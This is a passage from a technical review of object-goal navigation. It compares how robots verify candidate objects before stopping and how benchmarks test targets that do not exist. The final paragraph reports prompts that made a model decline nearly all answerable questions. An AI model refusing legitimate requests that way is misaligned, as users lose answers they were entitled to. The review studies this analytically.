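After the first view, the agent sets off towards the table. After the third, the average score is below the threshold, so the agent gives up on the table and goes back to exploring. A system that kept the highest score would walk up to the table and stop. The system also chooses between an object's stored labels by taking the one with the largest product of score and accumulated points, so if earlier views have established that an object is a couch, one later "bed" box doesn't change its label.

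Zhang and colleagues removed parts of this scheme one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.6 | 76.2 | 39.2 |
| No list of similar objects | 57.0 | 75.0 | 28.7 |
| No penalty when the detector stops reporting an object | 50.5 | 70.2 | 35.6 |
| Highest score instead of average | 51.4 | 67.9 | 32.1 |
| No fusion (the latest score overwrites the old one) | 44.5 | 55.0 | 27.8 |

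On HM3D v2, averaging scores raised the success rate by 8.3 points over taking the highest score and by 21.2 points over using no fusion. The list of similar objects made little difference on HM3D v2, which has six categories, but added 10.5 points on MP3D, which has 21 and so more pairs to confuse. Because these are success rates, the gains include targets the agent would otherwise have abandoned as well as false stops it avoided.

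Averaging removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. If a detector scores a particular sofa at about 0.7 as a bed from every angle, the average stays near 0.7, and more views only make the system more certain of the mistake. Zhang and colleagues still classify over 11% of episodes on each benchmark as stops at wrong objects, which they attribute mainly to persistent detection errors and faulty fusion. Their figure includes some correct stops at unlabelled targets.

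ApexNav marks an object that looks like the target but scores below the detection threshold as "suspected" and ignores it while there is still space to explore. When none is left, the agent goes to the suspected object with the highest score. On a standard benchmark, this last guess does not lower the agent's score. But if the agent were looking for a bed in a building without one, it would go to the most bed-like object it had seen, even though the threshold had correctly rejected that object.

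### A separate score for presence

Most open-vocabulary detectors use one score for both whether the image contains an object, such as a bed, and how well a particular box fits it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It presents a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object in an image. One part of the model uses the whole image to compute a single presence score, the probability that the named object is there. Other parts propose individual objects and score each on the assumption that the named object is there. The model multiplies each proposal's score by the presence score and keeps the proposal if the result is at least 0.5.

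Suppose the prompt is "bed" and the image shows a living room with a sofa. The sofa's outline might score 0.9 as the best match for a bed, but if the presence score is 0.3, the product is 0.27 and SAM 3 returns nothing. The surroundings can therefore help rule out an object that, on its own, resembles the target. They help less if a real bed is visible through an open door, because the presence score might then be 0.95 and the sofa would pass with 0.86.

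Carion and colleagues also changed their evaluation to count only predictions scoring above 0.5, which is closer to how a robot would use them. The usual detection metric, average precision, ranks boxes by score and ignores the scores' absolute values, so a model can do well on it and still have no threshold that works everywhere. To measure whether a model can tell that something is absent, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no answers and 0 for answers no better than chance.

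Adding the presence score raised this coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82. Training on hard negatives, which are phrases for absent objects that the model is prone to detect anyway, appears to matter more, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different training runs. Going from no hard negatives to 30 per image raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68 and barely changed the accuracy of the outlines. The full model reached 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. Replacing its presence score with the output of a separately trained VLM raised the coefficient to 0.86.

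A presence score can also suppress detections of objects that are there. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran SAM 3 on images of glass objects. It returned a detection in 93% of the images with the prompt "glass", but in 1% with "see-through object". The model's map of which pixels match the prompt located the glass almost equally well in both cases, so the presence score was blocking the detections. Setting the score to 1 recovers many detections lost this way, but the model can then no longer answer "none".

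SAM 3 nearly always accepted objects that were present when the request used a plain name, as most ObjectNav goals do. With descriptive requests, it may detect nothing even when the camera points straight at the target. Wu, Liu and Zhen also cite CAFE, a test on edited images in which SAM 3 and similar models made the opposite error, often accurately outlining an object in response to a misleading prompt that they should have rejected. They propose a new presence component, trained on images confirmed by people or by labels to lack the named object. It accepts or rejects using a threshold chosen for each prompt on validation images, so it may have the same difficulty in new surroundings as the verifier that Wu and colleagues tested.

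Changing the detector alone has so far made little difference in navigation. *DRIVE-Nav* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same exploration system on 3,000 HM3D-OVON episodes with the older detector OWLv2 and with SAM 3. Success was 45.6% with OWLv2 and 46.3% with SAM 3, a difference of about 21 episodes that could easily be chance. With SAM 3, success rose to 48.0% when a VLM proposed new wordings for targets that it could see but SAM 3 had missed, to 48.8% when the VLM instead checked each candidate in up to three images on the way to it, and to 50.2% with both additions. The paper doesn't report false stops, so it's unclear how many wrong candidates the presence score had already removed.

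## Checking a candidate before stopping

A detector assigns a candidate object, such as a sofa, a single score based on one image. A second check, or verifier, can use more evidence, including the room around the object and other views of it, some of which the agent must move to get. Verifiers differ mainly in how much of this evidence they gather before accepting or rejecting the candidate.

### One image and one question

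The simplest check is to ask a VLM a yes-or-no question about a single image, as *ReMemNav* does (Wu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). At each decision, the agent takes six images in a circle, which are joined into a panorama. A VLM uses the panorama to choose a direction and reports whether the target is visible. If it is, the system sends the VLM only the image from that direction and asks whether the target is really there. The agent begins its final approach only if the second answer is also yes. If the second answer is no, the agent treats the direction as one more place to explore.

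With Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, the agent succeeded in 56.2% of episodes on HM3D v2, compared with 45.9% without the second question. Removing its memory of places it had visited lowered the success rate by only 3.4 points. In the example episode from Wu, Zuo and colleagues, the agent without the check mistakes a chair for a sofa and stops, while the full agent rejects the chair and later reaches a sofa.

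The second question only narrows the task. It adds no evidence, because the same model has already seen the same image as part of the panorama. In the first query, the model must compare six images, pick a direction, explain the choice, describe the scene and decide whether the target is visible. Some of this agent's false reports therefore probably came from asking for too much at once rather than from images the model could not read. The extra successes came after long paths. SPL rose by only 0.8 points, and the average path ratio in successful episodes fell from about 0.46 to 0.39, as expected if the agent rejected a wrong object and kept searching.

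In *RTNav*, OWLv2 examines about 15 images a second and proposes candidates, and a larger VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, checks only those candidates. The robot heads for a candidate once the VLM confirms it. The VLM judges the candidate from the view in which OWLv2 detected it, which may be a glimpse from a doorway.

A yes-or-no question forces an answer even when the image doesn't show enough to decide, and small VLMs are unreliable even with a clear view. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, gave the right verdict on 68.7% of clear views of a target and 55.1% of clear views of a confuser.

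### Several stored views together

By the time an agent has crossed a room to reach a candidate, it has usually seen the object many times. Liang, Liao and Zhang (2026), in *ZONDA*, make use of those images. Their system stores the views of each candidate and gives each view a quality score:

$$Q = S \times f_{\text{area}} \times f_{\text{edge}}$$

Here S is the detector's confidence, and f_area runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the share of the image that the object fills. f_edge lowers the score if the object touches the border, because part of it may be out of the frame. A view that shows the whole object at a good size can therefore score higher than one in which the detector was more confident. When the robot reaches the candidate, the system picks the best close view and the best distant view and sends both to a VLM. The distant view shows what kind of room the object is in, and the close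 view shows its details. In the paper's example, this lets the VLM reject a small radio when the target is a television.

When Liang and colleagues made ZONDA rely only on the robot's first view of a candidate, success fell from 66.5% to 41.5% on HM3D v1 and from 48.2% to 30.2% on MP3D. Confining the robot to its starting floor lowered success by only 8.7 points on HM3D v1. But 41.5% is 11 points below the 52.5% they quote for VLFM, which has no such check. This is probably because a system with a verifier can use a detector that proposes candidates freely, since the verifier removes most of the mistakes. Without the verifier, those mistakes become false stops. The 25-point loss shows how heavily ZONDA depends on its check, but a system with a stricter detector would probably gain much less from the same check.

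Gao and colleagues run their check while the agent is still approaching. For each of up to three images, the VLM receives the image with the candidate's outline drawn over it, along with the images it has already judged. It answers "completely sure", "uncertain" or "definitely not". The system accepts the candidate at the first "completely sure" and rejects it at the first "definitely not". It also stores the position of each rejected object. On HM3D-OVON, adding the check to the reworded prompts raised success modestly, from 48.0% to 50.2%, and SPL from 28.9% to 32.6%.

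If all three answers are "uncertain", the system accepts the candidate. This is a reasonable default on a benchmark where the target always exists and a false stop is penalized no more than a timeout. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one would want the opposite default.

### Looking again from another place

*SG-Nav* (2024) builds a scene graph as the robot moves, which records the objects it has found and their spatial relations. A language model uses the graph to infer where the target is likely to be. When the detector reports the target, the system keeps observing it and accumulates a credibility score, so that it can abandon a false candidate. The graph lets the system test the detection against its surroundings, since a supposed bed is more plausible beside a wardrobe than facing a television. *SG-Nav* lists its reliance on a segmentation model as a limitation. If that model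 mislabels the nearby objects as well, the graph may support the wrong answer.

*STRIVE* also shows a VLM the candidate together with its surroundings, which lets the VLM classify a painting of a plant as decoration. Because this first view is often distant or partly blocked, the system then computes the best viewpoint on the path from the agent to the object and asks the VLM again from there. It makes only one such check, to avoid the detours of viewing an object from several sides.

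### Measuring the distance

In HarnessVLN, by Chen and colleagues, a harness vets the model's requests to stop, partly by using the depth camera to check the distance to the target. The harness records each refusal, and the agent then looks again, corrects the target's position, moves closer or backtracks. A premature request therefore wastes some steps but doesn't end the episode in failure.

The depth reading measures the distance to whatever region the system has selected, so a sofa 1.2 metres away passes even when the target is a bed. The "picture" episode, in which the harness accepted a stop that the benchmark then scored as a failure, may be an example. The identity check also adds little independent protection, because the same model proposes the stop and verifies it, using a different prompt for each.

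Chen and colleagues tested their components by adding them one at a time on 100 HM3D-OVON episodes. The table shows in how many episodes the agent came close enough to a target at any point on its path, and in how many it succeeded.

| Components | Came close enough | Succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tools only | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| + memory of past events | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| + map of places and objects | 71 | 53 | 18 |
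| + check on stop requests | 74 | 55 | 19 |

The check added two successes, which could easily be chance, and SPL fell from 34.2% to 33.0%. The check didn't narrow the gap between reaching a target and succeeding, which had shrunk mostly when the agent gained a memory of past events. In about one episode in five, the full system still reached a target without ending the search successfully.

### Why the gains differ so much

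Four of these papers, or parts of them, compare a system with and without its check.

| System | Evidence for the check | Benchmark | SR without check | SR with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZONDA | best near and far views | HM3D v1 | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| ZONDA | best near and far views | MP3D | 30.2% | 48.2% |
| ReMemNav | one image | HM3D v2 | 45.9% | 56.2% |
| DRIVE-Nav | up to three images on the way | HM3D-OVON | 48.0% | 50.2% |
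| HarnessVLN | images, depth and task record | HM3D-OVON, 100 episodes | 53% | 55% |

The gain from a check doesn't grow with the amount of evidence it uses. ReMemNav gained 10.3 points from a single image, while HarnessVLN gained two points from images, depth readings and a task record. The gain depends largely on how many wrong candidates reach the check and whether the agent can find the real target after rejecting one. The papers also use different benchmarks and models, and a success rate can't separate these influences. Wu and colleagues' counts of false stops and false rejects for CLOSER are more informative.

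### How CLOSER decides

CLOSER attaches to an existing navigation system and leaves its exploration unchanged. It takes over when a detector proposes a candidate, and then works as follows:

1. A tracker follows the candidate from image to image, and a segmentation model redraws its outline each time.
2. The system stores up to four views. A new image qualifies only if it differs enough from those already stored, according to CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers that can be compared. Once there are four views, the system keeps the most varied four out of the five.
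3. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B examines each view once, as it enters the store, and gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "uncertain".
4. A small neural network combines the probabilities from all the stored views into one verdict.
5. On a "yes" the agent stops at the candidate. On a "no" it resumes exploring. On "uncertain" it walks towards the candidate and repeats steps 1 to 4 with the images it collects on the way.
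6. If the candidate is less than 1 metre away and the verdict is still "uncertain", the system picks whichever of "yes" and "no" scores higher.

If the tracker loses the candidate, the agent goes back to exploring without a verdict.

The training label "uncertain" depends on the view, not on the model's confidence. A view gets this label, whatever the object is, if the object covers less than 2% of the image, fills less than 40% of its bounding box (a sign that something hides part of it), or is more than 3 metres away on average. All other views are labelled "yes" or "no" according to the simulator's annotations. The agent can improve each of these conditions by moving, so an "uncertain" label means that another view is likely to help.

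Wu and colleagues used 78,350 labelled detections from 108 buildings, including 18,320 rendered examples that supplied the confusers missing from ordinary searches.

Combining the views is more than averaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has three poor views of a sofa and one good one:

| View | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three poor views, each | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
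| One good view | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Average of all four | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Averaging the scores can give an uncertain result even when one good view is enough to decide. The network trains on sequences of views whose labels come only from the sufficient views, so it can let one good view outweigh several poor ones. Choosing varied views also helps, because consecutive images are often almost identical. On held-out candidates, the full system accepted 7.5% of non-targets, compared with 9.2% when it stored the four most recent images instead.

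In one episode in the paper, the agent is searching for a sofa. At step 34 it detects a candidate, and the verdict is "uncertain". It moves closer, and at step 37 a new view shows that the object is a bed, so it rejects the candidate and continues exploring. At step 63 it finds another candidate, also "uncertain". The view at step 72 is inconclusive, but the view at step 75 confirms that the object is a sofa, so the agent stops and the episode succeeds.

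### How the agent gets a better view

The shortest paths to a candidate run close to walls and corners, which can block the view. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their approach policy on routes that keep as far from walls as possible, planned by a program with access to the full map. The trained policy has no map and receives only the candidate's outline and the depth image. It proposes eight points at a time, spaced 25 cm apart.

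They compared this policy with four others on candidates whose first verdict was "uncertain". All five used the same verifier. A correct verdict counts only if it comes before the forced choice at 1 metre.

| Way of getting more views | Correct verdict | Confusers rejected | Extra path | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the spot | 32.4% | 26.1% | 0 m | 0% |
| Walk straight at the candidate | 61.7% | 54.3% | 2.84 m | 37.6% |
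| Go to one chosen viewpoint, as in *STRIVE* | 70.2% | 63.8% | 2.21 m | 25.4% |
| Learned route, one fixed prediction | 76.5% | 70.9% | 2.08 m | 18.1% |
| Learned route, sampled from several (CLOSER) | 83.6% | 78.4% | 1.69 m | 12.7% |

Turning on the spot, which leaves the distance unchanged, settled only a third of the cases. For every policy that moved the agent, correct verdicts and forced choices together made up at least 94% of candidates, so wrong early verdicts and lost candidates were rare. These policies differed mainly in how often the agent was still uncertain when it arrived. The policy in the last row has the shortest path among them because the agent can end the check as soon as the verdict is clear.

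The comparison somewhat favours CLOSER because CLOSER reimplemented the *STRIVE* strategy inside its own system. It still supports the idea behind *STRIVE*, since one well-chosen viewpoint worked better than walking straight ahead.

### Fewer false stops, but few extra successes

Wu and colleagues tested five stopping rules on VLFM, using the same HM3D v2 episodes. The first four columns of figures come from the paper. "Other failures" is what remains of 100%, and the last column is false stops divided by the sum of false stops and successes.

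| Stopping rule | SR | SPL | False stops | False rejects | Other failures | Claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own rule | 63.6% | 32.5% | 19.4% | 13.8% | 3.2% | 23% |
| Yes or no from GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 15% |
| Yes or no from a local VLM | 64.4% | 33.0% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 17% |
| Local VLM with "uncertain" | 65.3% | 33.6% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 12% |
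| The same, with approach (CLOSER) | 66.1% | 34.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 18.2% | 9% |

Both yes-or-no checks prevented many false stops, but the local one also rejected slightly more real targets than VLFM's own rule did, because it had to decide even when the view was poor. Allowing it to answer "uncertain" cut false stops by another 4.9 points but raised false rejects to 15.1%. In that version, VLFM kept exploring instead of approaching the candidate, and the agent abandoned a real bed if the route didn't happen to offer a better view. Having the agent approach the candidate lowered false rejects to 9.3%, so an "uncertain" answer is of limited use unless the agent then acts to resolve it.

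This improvement barely raises the success rate, because an agent that avoids a false stop only goes back to searching. In the sofa example, an agent that rejects the sofa at step 70 still has to find the bed in the next room before its steps run out. Most of the 17.5 points that CLOSER removed from false stops and false rejects therefore moved to other failure categories in the table.

If the rescued searches had succeeded at VLFM's usual rate, the 17.5 points would have added about 11 points of success. There are several likely reasons why they added so few. An agent that reaches a confuser first is often in a building where the real target is farther away, better hidden or harder for the detector to recognise. It has also used up some of its steps, and approaching the confuser takes more. VLFM's exploration is unchanged, so its map may send the agent back to the same area. Each newly tracked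 candidate starts with no stored views, so if the agent meets the same sofa again later, it may have to judge it from scratch.

The 2.5-point gain is also a net figure, because a verifier can cause searches to fail that would have succeeded. If it wrongly dismissed the target in one in twenty of VLFM's successful searches, and the agent never recovered, the success rate would fall by 3.2 points. The rescued searches would then have to add 5.7 points to produce the observed gain. The paper doesn't report how many episodes changed from failure to success or from success to failure.

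The last column matters more than SR to someone who has to act on the robot's answer. CLOSER cut the share of success claims that were wrong from nearly one in four to about one in eleven. If a benchmark deducted one point for each false stop, VLFM would score 63.6 − 19.4 = 44.2 and CLOSER 66.1 − 6.4 = 59.7, so CLOSER's lead would be 15.5 points instead of 2.5.

Wu and colleagues also attached CLOSER to seven other systems and ran all eight on Gibson, HM3D v1 and HM3D v2. SR and SPL rose in all 24 combinations, by an average of 3.6 and 2.0 points. Five systems that stopped on the output of a detector or a trained policy gained between 3.4 and 4.9 points of SR. ApexNav, which already combines detections from several views, gained only 0.7 to 1.8. This is consistent with the idea that CLOSER adds a check most systems lack, but it also runs its own detector and tracker in every system, so some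 of the gain may come from better detection.

### Confusers that fool both models

A second check works best if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a detector mistakes 20 out of 100 sofas for beds, and a verifier shown all 100 would mistake 10 for beds. If their errors are unrelated, the verifier will accept, on average, two of the detector's 20 false beds. If all 10 of the verifier's errors are among those 20, it will accept 10. The same verifier therefore removes 90% of the detector's errors in the first case and 50% in the second.

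For the hardest objects, actual errors are closer to the second case. The table shows the share of wrong candidates that led to a false stop on HM3D v2.

| Confusion | Detector alone | Yes-or-no verifier | CLOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa taken for a bed | 79.2% | 53.1% | 35.4% |
| Stool taken for a chair | 70.6% | 45.3% | 28.8% |
| Sink taken for a toilet | 64.8% | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| All other confusions | 46.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |

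Even after several views and a deliberate approach, the agent accepted more than a third of the sofas that the detector had proposed as beds. The detector and the verifier use the same images, in which a long, low, padded object looks much like a bed. In ReMemNav and HarnessVLN, the same model reports and confirms the target, so it can also repeat its own mistakes. ZONDA and RTNav avoid this by using a separate model for confirmation, but that model can still confuse objects that look alike.

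CLOSER's verifier may also confirm the wrong object. As the paper describes it, the model receives the whole image and the target's name, but not the candidate's outline. If the target is a bed and the candidate is a sofa, the model could answer "yes" because a real bed is visible through a door behind the sofa. Gao and colleagues' check avoids this ambiguity by drawing the candidate's outline on the image.

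Wu and colleagues found three recurring causes among the remaining failures. Sometimes the tracker jumps from one object to a similar one beside it, and the store then mixes views of both. Sometimes an obstacle still hides the candidate at 1 metre, and the system has to choose on poor evidence. This forced choice occurred in 9.8% of all episodes. Among candidates that began as "uncertain", 19.7% of forced choices were wrong. Finally, some objects remain ambiguous up close, such as daybeds made up as sofas, and more views can't settle those cases if the disagreement is about what counts as a bed.

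### What checking costs

Every step an agent takes to inspect a candidate counts against its 500-step limit. CLOSER's approach added an average of 1.69 metres for each candidate that began as "uncertain", or about seven forward moves, not counting turns. SPL rose in all 24 combinations, so the avoided failures outweighed the detours. A user who cares mainly about speed might disagree, because SPL ignores turns and the time the robot spends waiting for a model.

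The time a check takes varies widely. CLOSER's local model takes 0.28 seconds per stored view on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and needs 17.2 GB of its memory. A query to GPT-4o-mini took 1.38 seconds and cost 0.041 cents. ReMemNav's check added about 2.8 seconds on an RTX 4090, and each check in DRIVE-Nav's robot trials took about three seconds, with up to three checks per candidate. Wu and colleagues report that CLOSER, using up to four views, chose the correct answer out of three 86.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 80.7% for the local model, both with a single view. Preparing the local model took 111 hours of graphics-processor time and $518 for explanations written by GPT-4o. It was trained on only six target categories, and the full navigation tests used the same six.

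The standard simulator pauses while a model computes, so none of this delay affects SR. *RTNav* measured what happens when the clock keeps running and each search has 500 seconds. It included two older systems, L3MVN and TriHelper, which extends L3MVN with a VLM check on targets and ways of recovering from collisions and stalled exploration. On HM3D v1 with a paused simulator, TriHelper succeeded in 52.7% of episodes and L3MVN in 47.9%. With the clock running, TriHelper fell to 43.7% while L3MVN stayed at 47.7%. On HM3D v2, TriHelper led by 5.1 points with the simulator paused and trailed by 1.1 with the clock running. The check may not be the main cause, since TriHelper differs from L3MVN in other ways too, but the results show that an addition can raise SR on the standard benchmark and lower it when computing time counts.

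A verifier need not slow a search much. At 2.8 seconds each, ten checks would take 28 seconds out of 500. RTNav reduces the delay further by running its detector, mapping, movement and VLM in parallel, so the robot can keep moving towards its current destination while the VLM examines a candidate. In timed episodes on HM3D v2, RTNav succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for VLFM, although the two systems also explore differently.

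## Tests in which the target does not exist

Every building in a standard benchmark contains the target, so the benchmark does not penalize an agent that never reports the target absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent searching for a bed always answers "found" and a second can also answer "not found" when its search turns up nothing. In 100 buildings with a bed, the first stops at a real bed in 76 and the second in 70, because it sometimes gives up too soon. In 100 buildings without a bed, the first is wrong every time and the second correctly reports the absence in 60. A standard test uses only the first 100 buildings and ranks the first agent higher, although over all 200 the first is right 76 times and the second 130 times.

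New benchmarks still leave out searches for absent targets. *LangMap* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 18,000 search tasks covering 414 object categories, but its rules for generating category searches require at least one target on the floor where the agent starts. Absent targets can still get into a benchmark by accident. Miao and colleagues checked ten buildings from GOAT-Bench by hand and found that 9.9% of the descriptions of particular objects contained errors and another 29.9% were ambiguous. Some of the erroneous descriptions may match nothing in the building, and an agent that correctly found no match would still fail.

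A test with absent targets also needs targets that exist, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by always answering "not found" without searching. VLN-NF, the dataset by Su and colleagues, prevents this by pairing every false instruction with a true one.

### How VLN-NF produces a missing object

The dataset starts from REVERIE, an older collection of written instructions for finding objects in Matterport3D buildings. One of them sends the agent to the laundry room off the garage to turn off the exhaust fan. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints, and at each one it sees the full panorama. Su and colleagues turn an instruction into a false one in three steps:

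1. GPT-3.5 receives the instruction and a list of the objects in the target room. It replaces the target with a plausible object that isn't on the list, and changes the verb if necessary. In the laundry room, "turn off the exhaust fan" becomes "sit on the stool".
2. GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, looks for the new object in every panorama of the room, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. If it detects the object in any of them, GPT-3.5 has to choose another.
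3. If GLIP finds nothing, the false instruction enters the dataset beside the original. The two share a building, a starting point and a target room.

An agent can end the search by stopping and naming the target object, which counts as FOUND, or by answering NOT-FOUND.

| Part of the dataset | Buildings | Pairs | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 55 | 2,362 | 4,724 |
| Validation, buildings from training | 38 | 234 | 468 |
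| Validation, new buildings | 10 | 718 | 1,436 |

People then checked a random 5% of the data, looking through all the panoramas of each room for the supposedly missing object, and found errors in fewer than 2% of cases. If the sample was 5% of the 3,314 pairs, it had about 166 pairs and at most three errors, so the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. That would still be small compared with the agents' error rates.

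Su and colleagues kept only 45% of REVERIE's episodes. They dropped instructions without a clear target or room, cases where they could not choose a missing object using GPT-3.5 and GLIP, and rooms where a thorough walk would show less than 85% of the labelled objects. The filtering barely changed which objects the instructions mention. But the dropped rooms include those that are hardest to see in full, where an agent would also find it hardest to establish that an object is missing.

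### Fewer confusers than in a real home

Two of the construction steps remove the cases most likely to cause a false declaration. The prompt given to GPT-3.5 requires that the new target not look like any object in the room. GLIP then rules out any object that it detects there. For example, if GLIP detects a living room sofa as a bed with a score of 0.8, "bed" cannot become the missing object in that room.

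This makes the labels more reliable, since GLIP can't distinguish a sofa that it mistakes for a bed from a real bed that the annotators missed. It also means that VLN-NF probably has few rooms in which an agent looks for a bed and finds a sofa that resembles one. Some lookalikes must remain, because GPT-3.5 may not follow its instructions and another detector may misidentify objects that GLIP did not. Even so, an agent's rate of false FOUND answers on VLN-NF would probably be lower than its rate in an ordinary home.

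In VLN-NF, the target is missing only from the room named in the instruction. If the user asks for the stool in the laundry room and the only stool is in the kitchen, the correct answer is still NOT-FOUND. Su and colleagues chose this as a controlled starting point because people often name the wrong place for an object. A user who wants any stool in the building would need a different answer, and VLN-NF does not test that case. Searching one room exposes the agent to fewer objects it could mistake for the target than searching the whole building, but it also requires the agent to recognise where the room ends.

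### Scoring a search that should end with "not found"

SPL is undefined for a missing target, so Su and colleagues replaced it with REV-SPL, which stands for "reach, explore, verify":

$$\text{REV-SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S^r_i \, S^d_i \, C_i \, A_i \, B_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\max(\ell_i, p_i)}, \qquad B_i = \min\left(\frac{p_i}{\ell_i}, 1\right)$$

For episode i, S^r is 1 if the agent entered the target room at any point and 0 otherwise. S^d is 1 if the agent correctly answered FOUND or NOT-FOUND and 0 otherwise. C is coverage, the share of the room's labelled objects that the agent saw. p is the distance the agent walked while exploring the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search.

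A program computes the reference search route. If the instruction gives a landmark, such as "beside the chair", the missing object should be where the original one was, so the program computes the shortest route through all the viewpoints in the room from which the original object is visible. If there is no landmark, the program builds the route by repeatedly adding the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects, until the route covers all the objects or there is no new viewpoint to move to. The agent never sees this route during a test.

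The two length factors, A and B, reduce to one simple ratio. If the agent walks no farther than the reference, then max(p, ℓ) is ℓ, so the first factor is 1 and the second is p/ℓ. If it walks farther, the first factor is ℓ/p and the second is 1. Their product is therefore always the smaller of p/ℓ and ℓ/p, and an episode with the right room and the right answer scores

$$C \cdot \min\left(\frac{p}{\ell},\frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

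Suppose the reference search is 10 metres long and three agents each see 80% of the room's objects and correctly answer NOT-FOUND.

| Distance walked (p) | p/ℓ | ℓ/p | Smaller of the two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 10 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| 20 m | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

An agent's score drops as much for walking half the reference distance as for walking twice the reference distance. Su and colleagues wanted to discourage agents from giving up early, and an agent that answers NOT-FOUND at the doorway scores zero. But the first agent in the table gets half the credit, even though it saw as much as the second in half the distance. Coverage already penalises an agent that hasn't looked properly, so the second length factor mostly penalises a good choice of route.

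The formula as given makes no exception for true instructions, those whose target exists. An agent that sees the exhaust fan as soon as it enters the laundry room and answers FOUND without another step therefore has p = 0 and scores zero, even though its answer is correct.

REV-SPL is also a poor measure of whether an agent can recognise absence. An agent that followed the reference route perfectly in every room and always answered FOUND would be right in half the episodes and could score up to 50%. The highest score among the agents Su and colleagues tested was 6.1%, from ROAM, which they built for the task. The low scores therefore come largely from failing to reach the room and from exploring for too short or too long a distance. The share of correct answers is a better guide to false declarations.

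### Four adapted agents

Su and colleagues added a NOT-FOUND answer to four existing approaches to route-following and tested them on the 1,436 instructions in new buildings. DUET is a trained policy, which they trained further on VLN-NF. NavGPT and MapGPT both use GPT-4. NavGPT gives it written descriptions of what the agent sees, and MapGPT gives it a map in words. In the fourth approach, Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses among numbered markers drawn on the images. All figures in the table are percentages, and the fourth column is the third divided by the second.

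| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct answers among those that reached it | Coverage | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 63 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 66 | 59.1 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 47 | 63.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 56 | 80.9 | 1.5 |

Since half the instructions are true, a coin toss on arrival would be right 50% of the time, as would always answering FOUND. MapGPT did no better, with 47% over about 430 episodes, which puts its true rate between about 42% and 51%. Gemini did slightly better than chance. DUET's 63% is clearly above chance, but even after training on thousands of examples it gave the wrong answer in more than a third of the rooms it reached. NavGPT has the highest figure, but it reached only about 118 rooms, so its true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 74%, and those rooms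 are probably the easy ones.

MapGPT scores higher than Gemini on REV-SPL, although Gemini reached more rooms, saw more of their objects and gave the correct answer in more episodes. Gemini's average path inside the room was four times as long as MapGPT's, and the length factor apparently removed most of its credit.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the rate of false FOUND answers, which is the most direct measure of false success declarations in these tests. The share of correct answers can't supply it. Let a be the rate at which an agent answers FOUND when the object is there, and b the rate when it is missing. With equal numbers of both, the share of correct answers is

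$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

For DUET this is 0.63, so its rate of FOUND answers must be about 26 points higher in rooms that have the object than in rooms that don't. DUET could be answering FOUND in every room that has the object and 74% of those that don't, or in 26% of the rooms that have it and none of those that don't. Its rate of false FOUND answers is therefore between 0 and 74%, and MapGPT's is between about 7% and 100%. Both ranges assume that the agent reaches the room equally often with true and false instructions and always gives an answer. Su and colleagues observed that policies trained by imitation answer NOT-FOUND too early, which suggests that DUET is towards the lower end, but they give no figure.

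The definition of a correct answer also seems to ignore which object the agent stopped at. If the target is an exhaust fan in the laundry room and the agent stops at the tumble dryer and answers FOUND, its answer would count as correct. The reported figures could therefore leave out false declarations even in episodes where the target exists.

### Questions about objects that are not there

Absent objects also occur in tests of embodied question answering, in which an agent answers questions about a building from what it has seen there. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of indoor spaces and wrote questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% had no proper answer. That figure covers every kind of unanswerable question, including those about taste and those that could refer to several objects, so it is an upper limit on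 how often people ask about things that don't exist.

The AbstainEQA test has 1,636 questions that an agent should decline to answer and 1,636 ordinary ones. One group of the questions it should decline rests on a false assumption, such as asking what material the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. People declined to answer 94.2% of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.7%, GPT-5 13.2%, GPT-4o 10.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.9%. The models received a fixed sequence of images and did not have to search, so poor exploration can't explain the gap between them and people. An agent with the same weakness could reach the right room, look at everything in it and still answer as though the object were there.

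The set also includes answerable questions, and prompts that encouraged models to decline made them refuse more of these. On the stored images, a general prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.6% to 75.9%. But the share of its refusals that were justified (its precision) fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. In the version where the agent explores for itself, a more detailed prompt led one system to decline 99.5% of the unanswerable questions but also nearly all the answerable ones.

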